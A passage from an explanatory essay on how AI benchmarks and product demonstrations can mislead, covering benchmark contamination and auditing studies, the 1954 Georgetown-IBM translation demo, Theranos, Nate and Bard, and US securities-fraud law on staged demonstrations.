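FrontierMath also raised suspicions of contamination. Branford and Kraft say that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, that OpenAI and Epoch kept this secret until o3 was announced, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Their conclusion that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation" goes too far. The secrecy was a serious mistake, because readers needed to know about the funding to judge the result. But Epoch later published a much lower score for its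 funder's model, which is some evidence that the money had not bought favourable treatment.

Newer models have since passed both of o3's scores, and the best models now do far better on other tests from the period. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles for which Epoch AI now lists a top score of 96%.

### Do models do better on the benchmarks that companies report?

The Llama 4 and o3 cases drew attention because something looked wrong, so they may be unusual. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem across the industry. If companies train their models for the benchmarks they advertise, or advertise only the benchmarks their models do well on, the models should look more capable on advertised benchmarks than on others.

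To compare scores from different benchmarks, the researchers assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With enough overlapping results, a computer can estimate all these quantities together, so two models need not have taken the same tests.

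The researchers counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight leading AI companies had published a score on it. They used only benchmarks created since 2024, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. That left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with ten unreported ones on which many models had been tested. They estimated each model's ability twice, once from each group, putting one benchmark in both groups each time to keep the scales comparable.

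Models looked slightly better on the reported benchmarks, by an average of 0.12 units. The researchers describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, though at the rate they measured, 0.55 units a year, it is slightly more than a fifth. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random. On average, the probability of a difference at least as large as the real one arising by chance was 22%. They concluded there was no statistically significant evidence that companies were optimising for benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

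This result is evidence against the view that training for advertised benchmarks typically makes models look a year ahead of their real ability, because the test would probably have detected an effect that large. But 19 benchmarks are too few to detect a small effect. A rough calculation from the reported probabilities suggests that the difference would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be statistically significant. Competing companies are often only a few months apart, so a smaller effect could still change which of them appears to be ahead.

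The researchers' data also leave out some of the behaviour that critics worry about most. They avoided models heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, because those would distort their estimates of general ability. That was sensible for tracking progress, but it makes the data less likely to include anything like the experimental Maverick. Their benchmarks also don't include LMArena. Some of their scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used consistent settings, so companies could not have inflated those scores by choosing generous settings.

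Their definition of a reported benchmark is also broad. Suppose a company publishes its score on a programming test for one model, then leaves the test out of the next launch because the new model did badly on it. The test would count as reported both times. To detect such omissions, researchers would need to know all the scores a company had before each launch and compare the published ones with the rest.

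Training aimed at unreported benchmarks would narrow the difference too. However, a large difference would not have proved cheating, since companies naturally report tests of the abilities they have worked hardest to improve. Google DeepMind, one of the eight companies, paid for the study and employed two of its five researchers. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, and the published code makes this possible.

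### Faulty questions

Faulty benchmarks can also make a launch table misleading. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They took some of the benchmarks from the launches of five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the rest from papers at a major AI conference. The agent found major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. For example, a task's instructions might call for a program that wasn't installed, or a correct answer might be marked wrong because of a missing blank line.

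The rate was lowest for mathematics (13%) and coding (14%) and highest for medicine and safety (about 42%). Mathematical problems usually have one answer that a computer can check, whereas many safety tests use another AI model to judge the responses.

The auditor also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues checked an earlier version's findings against lists of known faults in three benchmarks. By their strict standard, only 41% to 58% of the findings matched a listed fault, and the auditor missed 17% to 38% of the listed faults. If it was equally accurate everywhere, the true share of seriously faulty tasks would be between 13% and 22%. This rough estimate may be too low because the lists were incomplete. When the researchers checked some of the unmatched findings by hand, most were real faults.

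Removing the flagged tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. The rise doesn't by itself show that those tasks were broken, because an AI auditor may mistake a hard task for a broken one, and removing hard tasks would also raise scores. However, OpenAI has independently stopped using SWE-bench Verified for its internal tests, and the auditor had flagged both of the tasks that OpenAI named as examples of unreliable marking.

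Faults like these give the company launching a model another choice, because it can leave out tasks it considers broken and compare its score with a rival's score on the full set. The faults themselves don't automatically favour the company, since its rivals face the same tasks. Faulty tasks can also help expose contamination. If a task's tests reject correct solutions and accept only a solution that the instructions don't describe, a model that passes has either matched it by luck or been exposed to it before.

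### Academic papers that understate AI

Independent researchers can make the opposite error by testing old or weak models and presenting the results as the limits of AI. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Using Epoch AI's combined index, they could compare the models tested in about two-thirds of these papers with the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

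The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points.

The true gap may be considerably smaller. Most papers did not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. If their estimate was too late, a model that was new when tested would look outdated. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully, so the true gap for all papers probably lies between 3.52 points and the overall estimate.

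The gap matters most when a paper's conclusions are broader than its test. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the papers' abstracts presented their findings as being about AI in general rather than the models tested. Of the full papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% said whether this ability had been switched on. When a hospital manager reads that "AI" failed a diagnostic test, the test may have used a cheap model with its most useful feature turned off.

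Academics usually have less to gain from these choices than companies do from theirs. They may use a cheaper model because their budget is small, and a new generation of models can come out before their paper is published. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests with better models, so they don't know how many of the papers' negative findings would change.

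## Do demonstrations change who gets funded?

A successful demonstration doesn't necessarily cause the funding that often follows it. Good technology tends to impress audiences and attract investment, and companies usually hold demonstrations when funders are already interested.

Suppose investors consider 100 start-ups, half of them good and half poor. They decide from documents alone, and fund 60% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones. 80% of the good start-ups and 30% of the poor ones also give a smooth demonstration, but no investor attends. Investors will still fund 46% of the start-ups that gave a smooth demonstration and only 21% of the others.

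A researcher could measure how a demonstration affects funding by showing it to a randomly chosen group of investors and not to others. Nobody did this in the famous cases, so the evidence about them comes mainly from dates, budgets and what the funders said later.

### Georgetown and IBM, 1954

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated Russian sentences into English while journalists watched. The operator, who knew no Russian, typed "Mi pyeryedayem mislyi posryedstvom ryechi", and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day.

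Leon Dostert of Georgetown University organised the project with IBM. John Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reconstructed how the system worked. It had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words, stems and endings. Dostert and Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, chose just over sixty sentences for it to translate. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes."

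Each Russian item had at most two English translations, and the program chose between them by looking for number codes on the neighbouring items. The verb *yavlyayetsya*, for example, could become "appears" or "constitutes". Garvin had given "Vladimir" the code for "appears", which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", and "understanding" the code for "constitutes", which produced a sentence about international understanding and politics. He chose these codes to suit his own sentences rather than to reflect how Russian works, so the program would have chosen "appears" even in a sentence saying that Vladimir constituted a problem.

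In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, Garvin put the code on "compounds", although the subject of the verb was "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". The sentences also had few of the features that make translation hard. None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause, and few needed "the" or "a", which Russian lacks.

The demonstration was still partly genuine. With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated many more chemistry sentences that followed the same few patterns. The dozen or so sentences on general subjects worked only because Garvin had written dictionary entries specifically for them. Journalists mostly quoted the general sentences because their readers could judge those more easily.

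IBM was open about the system's 250 words and six rules, and nearly every newspaper mentioned them. Dostert called the system a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. But he also predicted that computers might be translating in important fields within three to five years, and that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration supported neither forecast, because rules fitted to sixty known sentences don't show how many more rules an unfamiliar page would need.

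### The boom and the cut

According to Hutchins, the demonstration immediately brought in money from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was a good friend of Dostert's. Georgetown received about $400,000 over three years through the National Science Foundation, and later nearly $1.5 million.

The word "immediate" is hard to reconcile with the list of government grants published by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC, 1966). Georgetown's first grant on the list dates from June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The list shows only two research grants from the National Science Foundation before 1956, both to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for a total of $43,500. It may omit some early or secret payments, but it doesn't suggest that the demonstration prompted a rush of funding.

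They had other reasons to pay. In June 1952, a Defense Department official had told a conference at MIT that he expected his department to fund research on machine translation. *The Dostoevsky Machine in Georgetown*, a history of the project, traces the work partly to American alarm at the rapid growth of Soviet science. The budgets fit that explanation. The Air Force, the largest funder on ALPAC's list, raised its spending from $800,000 in fiscal 1958 to $1.5 million in fiscal 1959, the first budget year to begin after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

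The best evidence that the demonstration did matter comes from the Soviet Union. Dmitri Panov, who directed a scientific institute in Moscow, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the system. That October he wrote a survey that led the KGB to support machine translation, and Soviet researchers began work within months. Panov had no friendship with Dostert that could have swayed him, but the Soviet authorities had also become more tolerant of computer research after Stalin's death, which may have contributed to their support. A report by the US House of Representatives (1960) still described the experiment as the first success in the field.

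The demonstration probably affected who received American funding more than whether any was available. Dostert had arrived at the 1952 conference as a sceptic who had done no research in machine translation. By the late 1950s his university, Georgetown, had the largest machine translation group in the United States. However, the CIA's money did not go to developing the method it had seen, because Georgetown's researchers abandoned the 1954 codes after examining them for a few months.

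The boom ended badly, with ALPAC concluding in 1966 that there was no useful machine translation and no predictable prospect of any. It printed samples from four recent systems. One, descended from Georgetown's later work, translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". For comparison, ALPAC printed eleven sentences like those in the 1954 demonstration, which were much more readable, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". The committee's chairman, John Pierce (1965), nevertheless rejected a commentator's description of the first researchers as "charlatans and crooks".

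Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this comparison was unfair because the later systems were translating scientific text that nobody had prepared for them, while the 1954 system only had to handle sentences its makers had chosen. Using a staged demonstration as the standard for honest tests made twelve years of work look like a step backwards.

Even so, ALPAC's main argument rested on the supply and cost of human translation rather than on the comparison. The committee found that translators were plentiful, with one government service using only about 300 of the 4,000 it had under contract in a typical month. It also found that the Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translation with human editing, but only $33 for translation by outside contractors. These findings would have been just as damaging if the 1954 demonstration had never happened. Georgetown had received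 no funding since 1963, so the report can't have caused that cut.

ALPAC's report is reputed to have ended nearly all American government support for the field for more than two decades. According to Language Log's *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights*, one exception was that the Air Force kept supporting Systran, which originated at Georgetown.

### Start-up pitches

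A study of many similar funding decisions can isolate the effect of a presentation better than a single historical case can. For *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) collected 1,139 videos that start-ups had made when applying to five American accelerators, which give young companies training and a small, fixed investment. Half of the videos lasted 68 seconds or less. Software rated the founders' facial expressions ten times a second, along with their tone of voice and choice of words, and Hu and Ma combined the ratings into a single measure of how positive the delivery was.

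The accelerators funded 8.5% of the start-ups overall, but 12.3% of the fifth with the most positive delivery and 6.1% of the fifth with the least. Hu told UBC Sauder, his university's business school, that smiling for ten more seconds in a one-minute video raises the chance of investment by about 15%. That is a relative increase, from 8.5% to just under 10%. The link between delivery and funding hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the founders' education and experience, though founders may differ in ways that don't appear on a CV.

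Among the start-ups that got funding, those with more positive pitches later grew more slowly and were less likely to raise further venture capital or to survive.

This could happen even if enthusiasm doesn't harm a company. Suppose an accelerator marks founders out of ten for quality and for enthusiasm, and funds everyone whose marks add up to at least 12. A founder with 9 for enthusiasm needs only 3 for quality, while one with 4 for enthusiasm needs 8. If enthusiasm has no effect on a company's success, the enthusiastic founders who get funding will do worse on average, because the accelerator accepts lower quality from them. Hu and Ma prefer this explanation.

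Hu and Ma also ran an experiment in which 102 management students each watched ten randomly assigned pitches and decided which start-ups to back, earning more course credit if they chose well. The students thought start-ups with more positive pitches were more likely to survive, when in fact they had been less likely to. They attribute about 82% of the bias to such mistaken beliefs and the rest to a simple preference for positive founders. The experiment would have been more convincing if the students had seen the same script delivered in two ways, since enthusiastic founders may also have had more appealing ideas.

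Delivery affected the funding chances of all-female founding teams about nine times as strongly as those of all-male teams.

The study is only indirect evidence about product demonstrations. Its videos mostly introduced the founders and their idea, so investors had little else to judge. The accelerators were also investing only $20,000 to $150,000 at a time, which hardly justifies weeks of checking. But the Theranos case below suggests that investors with $100 million at stake are no more careful.

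### Claims to use AI

A company can also try to attract investors by calling itself an AI company, without showing them anything. In 2019 the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European companies known as AI start-ups and found no evidence of AI in 40% of them. Its researchers read each company's website and product documents, according to TechHQ's *AI will attract investors, but only substance pays* (2019).

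This finding does not mean that 40% of the companies were lying. MMC's David Kelnar referred to companies that people "assume and think are AI companies", and journalists or databases may have given some of them the label. The researchers could also have missed AI that a company used without advertising it, or accepted a false claim on a website. Some companies do stand accused of lying. Risk Management Magazine's *Criminally Overhyped* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate in connection with $40 million raised from investors.

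Researchers now try to detect exaggeration by comparing what a company says about AI with what it does. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a paper on Chinese companies, describes how the methods have developed. Early studies counted AI terms in annual reports. Later ones compared these counts with the share of a company's staff or job advertisements that involve AI, so a company that talked a lot about AI but had few specialists would stand out. But companies can write cautious reports and exaggerate in slides and promotional images, which a word count would miss. Some researchers have therefore begun using software to check whether a company's pictures match its text.

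*How to Disclose?* (2026) found that crowdfunding campaigns that disclosed their use of AI were less likely to succeed and raised less money. It tested two possible explanations, that backers suspect creators of exaggerating their technology and that they think people who rely on AI are less capable. Careful wording reduced the harm to fundraising. The same claim could still attract venture investors, because they want a share in a company that might grow enormously, whereas crowdfunding backers usually want a particular product.

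### Bard and Alphabet's share price

Share prices react within hours, so other causes have less time to affect them. In February 2023 Google published an advertisement in which Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. A telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. On 8 February, as news of the mistake spread, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

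Alphabet's shares moved by perhaps 2% on an ordinary day at that time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall. Investors had apparently learned something that lowered their opinion of the company, but it is much harder to say what. Microsoft had presented a new version of its Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, the day before. Google also held an event in Paris on the day of the fall that many viewers found underwhelming. Part of the drop merely reversed a rise of more than 4% the previous day.

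Microsoft's Bing demonstration also contained mistakes, including misstated figures from a clothing company's accounts, but these came to light about a week later and there was no similar fall in Microsoft's shares. If investors had been reacting to factual errors alone, both companies' shares should have fallen. Investors probably took Bard's mistake as a sign that Google was rushing to catch up.

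Neither the fall in Alphabet's share price nor its later recovery shows whether investors were right. By mid-May, the shares were worth more than before the mistake, but other technology shares had risen too. The $100 billion loss was in market value, not money Alphabet could have spent, and the company had ample cash and continued to fund Bard. A start-up about to raise money could have suffered much more from the same mistake.

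### Why didn't Theranos's investors test the device?

Theranos's rigged demonstrations were only part of its appeal. Investors also saw reports with Pfizer's logo, a contract with Walgreens, and a board that included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, each of which seemed to show that someone well informed had already checked the technology. Daniel Mosley, a lawyer who invested about $6 million and introduced several wealthy families to the company, considered the report with Pfizer's logo the most thorough evidence he had seen.

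Some investors worried that they would be shut out of the deal if they checked for themselves. The DeVos family put in $100 million. Lisa Peterson, who handled the family's investments, testified in 2021 that her firm had been careful not to upset Holmes in case she did not invite them back.

Investing without a test can be reasonable. Suppose an investor believes there is a 90% chance of doubling $100 million and a 10% chance of losing it all. The expected gain without a test is $80 million. A perfect test would raise it to $90 million by letting the investor avoid the loss. But if asking for the test has more than a one in nine chance of ending the deal, the expected gain is higher without asking.

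The weak point is the 90%. An honest founder has little reason to exclude a rich investor for wanting to compare a few blood tests, so an investor who expects to be excluded for asking should become less confident in the device. If everyone's confidence depends on the other investors and partners, even a long list of them may have done very little checking.

Investors could check Theranos's central claim, that it needed only a finger prick of blood, by buying a test. Bill Maris, who ran the investment firm Google Ventures, said in 2015 that the firm had sent an employee to Walgreens for a Theranos test. The store wanted more blood than a finger prick could supply, and the firm did not invest. Brian Grossman testified that he had also tried the service and that staff had taken blood from his vein, but his hedge fund still put $96 million into Theranos.

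### When a showing informed the buyer

In December 2013 the London start-up DeepMind reported that its program had learned to play seven Atari video games using only the screen image and the score. The program outperformed earlier programs on six of the games and an expert human player on three. Google bought DeepMind the following month for a reported £400 million. The two companies must have been talking before the results came out, so the publication can't have started Google's interest, although DeepMind may have shown Google the work privately.

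The results were good evidence of what they appeared to show. Other people had designed the games decades earlier to challenge human players, and the games' own software calculated the scores. DeepMind used the same kind of network for all seven games and let it learn each one, whereas Garvin had written codes by hand for each sentence. DeepMind did choose which games to report from the dozens available. In 2015 it published results for an improved program on 49 games. The program reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them, but scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long series of correct moves before the first reward. The original seven had therefore given a somewhat flattering but not false picture.

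GPT-4's biology exam in 2022 was informative for a similar reason, since Bill Gates rather than OpenAI had chosen it. Its effect on funding is less clear. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and it announced several billion more in January 2023. Gates had left Microsoft's board in 2020 but still advised the company, so his approval may have helped. But by the 2023 announcement Microsoft had better evidence than one exam, because its own researchers had been using an early version of GPT-4 and the public had been using ChatGPT for nearly two months.

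| Showing | Who set the task? | Who judged the result? | What did wider use or testing find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM, 1954 | The makers, who fitted the rules to their own sentences | Journalists, most of whom could not read the Russian | Researchers abandoned the method |
| Theranos's demonstrations | Theranos | Theranos, which could change or remove results | The device could run only about 12 tests |
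| DeepMind's Atari results, 2013 | The games' designers, though DeepMind chose the games | The games' own scoring | Strong play on many other games, and complete failure on a few |
| GPT-4's biology exam, 2022 | Gates, using questions from an exam board | An answer key and an outside expert | Broad ability, with frequent factual errors |

A task set by an outsider is most informative if the maker can't tailor the system to it. If a journalist in 1954 had brought a page from a Russian chemistry journal, most of its words would have been missing from the machine's vocabulary. Dostert had openly said the system could not yet translate a Russian book, so the failure need not have embarrassed him. The CIA could still have decided the research was worth funding, but with a better idea of how long it would take.

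## When does a staged demonstration become fraud?

In the United States, a staged demonstration can become securities fraud if someone uses it to raise money from investors while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it misrepresents something important. The law covers private start-ups as well as public companies. But much of the staging that misleads sensible viewers is legal.

### What has to be proved

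The main rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which bans false statements, half-truths and deceptive schemes in connection with buying or selling securities. How much an accuser must prove depends on who brings the case.

| What they must prove | Prosecutors | SEC | Investors who sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false or misleading statement, or a deceptive scheme | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That it mattered to a reasonable investor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
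| State of mind | Deliberate fraud, beyond reasonable doubt | Intent or recklessness, though carelessness is enough for some charges | Intent or recklessness |
| Reliance, meaning that investors acted because of the deception | No | No | Yes |
| A loss that the deception caused | No | No | Yes |

Cruise's trimming of the bush probably wouldn't meet the test of importance, since few investors would have paid less for GM shares if they had known about it, but a truck's inability to drive clearly would.

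In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit defined recklessness as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care", which is much worse than carelessness. Before they can demand the company's internal documents, investors who sue must also set out facts that make fraud at least as likely as any innocent explanation. Someone who has only seen a demonstration will rarely have such facts.

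Proving a loss can be just as hard. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected a suit against the bank Comerica because the drop in its share price was "modest, typical, and quickly reversed", according to Paul, Weiss' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal on Loss Causation Grounds*. Shareholders would therefore struggle to sue over a misleading video if the share price barely moved when the truth came out.

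### Praise, forecasts and half-truths

Courts dismiss fraud claims based on puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, such as "the future of shopping." A specific statement like "completes 95% of orders without a human" is not puffery.

Many phrases are harder to classify. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan ruled on a complaint that GM had exaggerated how close Cruise was to running a driverless taxi business. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) reports that the judge dismissed claims over phrases such as "fully driverless" but allowed claims over "Level 4 autonomy", an engineering term for a car that needs no human help within set limits. The two phrases mean much the same to an investor, but Level 4 is a technical standard, and the judge could not tell at that early stage whether the cars met it.

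In another case, the software company GitLab benefited from writing "we believe" and "we think" in its statements about AI, because the judge read these words as optimism rather than fact. Pao and colleagues, whose law firm defends companies, expect some companies to respond to such rulings with vaguer descriptions. That would make demonstrations even harder to judge, because outsiders can only check precise claims.

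Companies have some legal protection when their forecasts prove wrong, partly because of a lawsuit over an Apple disk drive. In the early 1980s Apple implied that its new Twiggy drive had passed rigorous tests, while its engineers knew that it had many faults and would not be ready in time. A jury awarded shareholders $100 million, although the judge later overturned the verdict. According to Park, the case alarmed technology companies, which successfully lobbied for limits on such suits. Under a 1995 law, investors generally can't sue a public company over a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't show that the speaker knew it was false. The protection doesn't extend to claims about the present, so a chief executive has much less room for error in describing what a robot can do now than in predicting what it will do in two years.

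A true video can still mislead by omission. Companies have no general duty to tell investors everything important, but they must not leave out facts that would change the meaning of what they do say. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells a half-truth by saying only that he had dessert. A start-up that shows investors a clip of a robot folding a shirt, and makes no claim about it, may be within the law. If it adds that the robot "folds laundry reliably" but doesn't mention that seven of ten takes failed, it has probably told a half-truth.

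The ban on deceptive schemes goes further, because a rigged demonstration can be a deceptive act even if nobody says anything untrue during it.

Courts also consider what else the company disclosed. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a fraud claim based on a drug company's advertising slogan, partly because investors had access to fuller information, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Deems Company's Snappy Slogan Inadequate Support for Securities Fraud* (2025). (Cooley represented the drug company.) By similar reasoning, the blog post linked from Google's Gemini video might have helped Google defend against an investor lawsuit, even if most viewers never opened it.

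### Holmes and Milton

In January 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors. It acquitted her of the charges concerning patients and could not agree on three others concerning investors. One of the four counts was for conspiracy, and the other three were for payments from Daniel Mosley, the DeVos family's firm and Brian Grossman's hedge fund. These investors had not checked the device thoroughly, but that was no defence because prosecutors did not have to prove that the victims had been careful.

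The jury did not specify which of Holmes's claims it found fraudulent, so the verdict is not a ruling on the rigged demonstrations in particular. The jurors had also heard about the reports with Pfizer's logo and the other companies' analysers.

In February 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld Elizabeth Holmes's conviction and her sentence of just over eleven years. She has asked the Trump administration to shorten the sentence (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). In September 2026, her victims received notice that she would move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027 to serve the rest of her sentence (Lindsay, *Elizabeth Holmes to Be Released From Prison and Sent to Halfway House*, 2026).

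A Manhattan jury convicted Trevor Milton of securities fraud and wire fraud in October 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, while he was still free and appealing. The pardon spared him the punishment but didn't establish that he had told the truth about the truck. Park had predicted in 2022 that both convictions would probably survive an appeal. Holmes's did, but Milton was pardoned before the appeals court could rule.

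Park also suggested that prosecutors may have singled out Holmes and Milton because they were famous and had fallen so far. Fame may well affect which cases prosecutors pursue, but they also charge obscure founders. In August 2026 a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman, founder of the little-known cryptocurrency start-up Block Bits, of fraud. According to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*, he had falsely told investors that its automatic trading platform was already operating. Like Milton, he had made false claims about a product's current state, and such claims are much easier to disprove than forecasts.

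### Nate's hidden workers

The clearest recent case of alleged hidden human operation is Nate, an app that offered to complete purchases on any shopping website with one tap. In April 2025, prosecutors and the SEC brought parallel cases against its founder, Albert Saniger. He pleaded not guilty that December and is free on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). No court has yet ruled on the allegations below.

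Saniger told investors AI made the purchases, except in a few unusual cases. Prosecutors allege in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the orders by hand. Prosecutors also say he restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate and told employees the figures were a trade secret.

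One investor did much of the checking that Theranos's investors had failed to do. An employee of the firm made a test purchase and asked Saniger how often a human had to step in. According to the SEC (2025), he answered in February 2020 that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for the customers and shopping sites Nate was targeting. The firm invested $4 million that April and another $5.4 million the following year.

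The test purchase was almost worthless as evidence, because it would have gone through whether software or a contractor placed the order. The SEC alleges that Saniger also kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He allegedly also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that staff could promptly complete any orders these people placed later, which would mean that even an unsupervised trial at home was staged.

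An investor who used an email address the company did not recognize might have noticed slower service. The company's payroll would have been better evidence, because a start-up that automates 97% of its orders should not need hundreds of people to place them.

The alleged crime was misleading investors about the contractors, not using them. Many companies have people do a job while they build software to automate it. Nate could have told investors it was doing this, though it would probably have raised less money.

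### Why did Tesla's shareholders and customers get different rulings?

Tesla's shareholders and its California customers sued separately over claims about self-driving. One judge dismissed the shareholders' suit in 2024, and another let the customers sue as a group in August 2025. The suits concerned different statements, and neither judge decided whether Tesla's 2016 video was fraudulent.

The shareholders challenged statements Elon Musk had made between 2019 and 2023. The judge let them rewrite their complaint (Stempel, 2024), but the new version also failed, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in December 2025. It found that at least four of Musk's eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the shareholders had not shown he didn't believe them. It also held that when Musk called the technology "capable of zero intervention drives", he did not mean it was already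 fully autonomous, partly because he had mentioned that he still had to intervene.

That is a fair reading of Musk's statement, but it shows how little he promised. He had in effect described the best take, and his statement would be true even if most drives needed help.

The shareholders also failed to show intent. Tesla had repeatedly warned that the technology was complex and might take longer than planned, and the Ninth Circuit thought these warnings made fraud less likely. Musk's claim to be deeply involved in the engineering wasn't enough, because the shareholders could not connect it to any specific fact he had learned that contradicted his statements. They might have found such evidence in Tesla's internal documents, but the case ended before they could demand them. The court refused to reconsider in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About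 Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). Tesla has since asked a court to dismiss a newer investor suit, which it calls nearly identical (Ruscoe, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*, 2026).

The customers relied mainly on California consumer law, which prohibits advertising that would deceive a reasonable buyer. Most such claims don't require proof that the seller meant to deceive. The customers challenged Tesla's statement that its cars already had all the hardware needed for full self-driving, which is a claim about the present. Tesla pointed to its warnings again, but this time they did not help. According to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's summary of the order, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), the judge reasoned that a buyer could accept that self-driving was awaiting regulators' approval and still believe that the car had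 the right hardware.

The customers also had to show that they had all seen the claim. The claim was on Tesla's Autopilot web page from October 2016 to August 2024, and the judge inferred that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the software would have read it. She did not let customers sue as a group over Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country, because few people seemed to have noticed it. One of his tweets about it got only about 300 responses.

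On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned her order. It held that the customers had not shown everyone in the group saw the hardware claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues. The customers have asked the full court to restore the group claim, as Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports.

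If the ruling stands, most of these buyers will probably get nothing through the courts. The customer who brought the case had paid an extra $8,000, which is far less than it would cost to hire experts and fight Tesla alone. Many other buyers were never in the group because they had agreed to settle disputes by private arbitration.

Regulators can bring a case without finding customers who all saw the same page. California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought its own case over Tesla's self-driving claims, and in October 2026 Claims Journal reported that Tesla had dropped its "self-driving" branding to appease European regulators.

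Both customers and shareholders have sued Apple over its delayed Siri features. Apple agreed to settle the customers' suit. It asked a judge to dismiss the shareholders' suit, arguing that they had no proof of fraud, according to SQ Magazine. Craig Federighi's statement that Apple filmed real working software would not fully answer such claims, which also depend on what Apple's executives knew about the software's reliability.

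### When an AI company sells shares

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. If the final version contains an important false statement or half-truth, investors can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defences. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, so they have a strong reason to ask for the data behind a claim. The 1995 protection for forecasts doesn't apply to a first public offering, although courts still give some weight to specific warnings.

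Anthropic filed an S-1 in 2026. That October it reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). A bank can check this figure against the company's records, which it can't do with a video of Claude writing a program. The figure could still mislead an investor who took it to mean that Claude did 90% of the engineers' work. Anthropic reduced that risk by explaining that its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

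In an amended filing in November, Anthropic said that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, and that it had based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Tesla's 2016 video would have been much less misleading if it had opened with a similar distinction between what the company expected and what it had observed.

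A company preparing to sell shares can generally keep publishing ordinary product information for its customers, including launch videos, so flattering demonstrations can continue after it files an S-1. Lawyers tend to fill these filings with warnings about what could go wrong, and investors may find it hard to tell which warnings describe problems the company already has.

### Demonstrations inside a company

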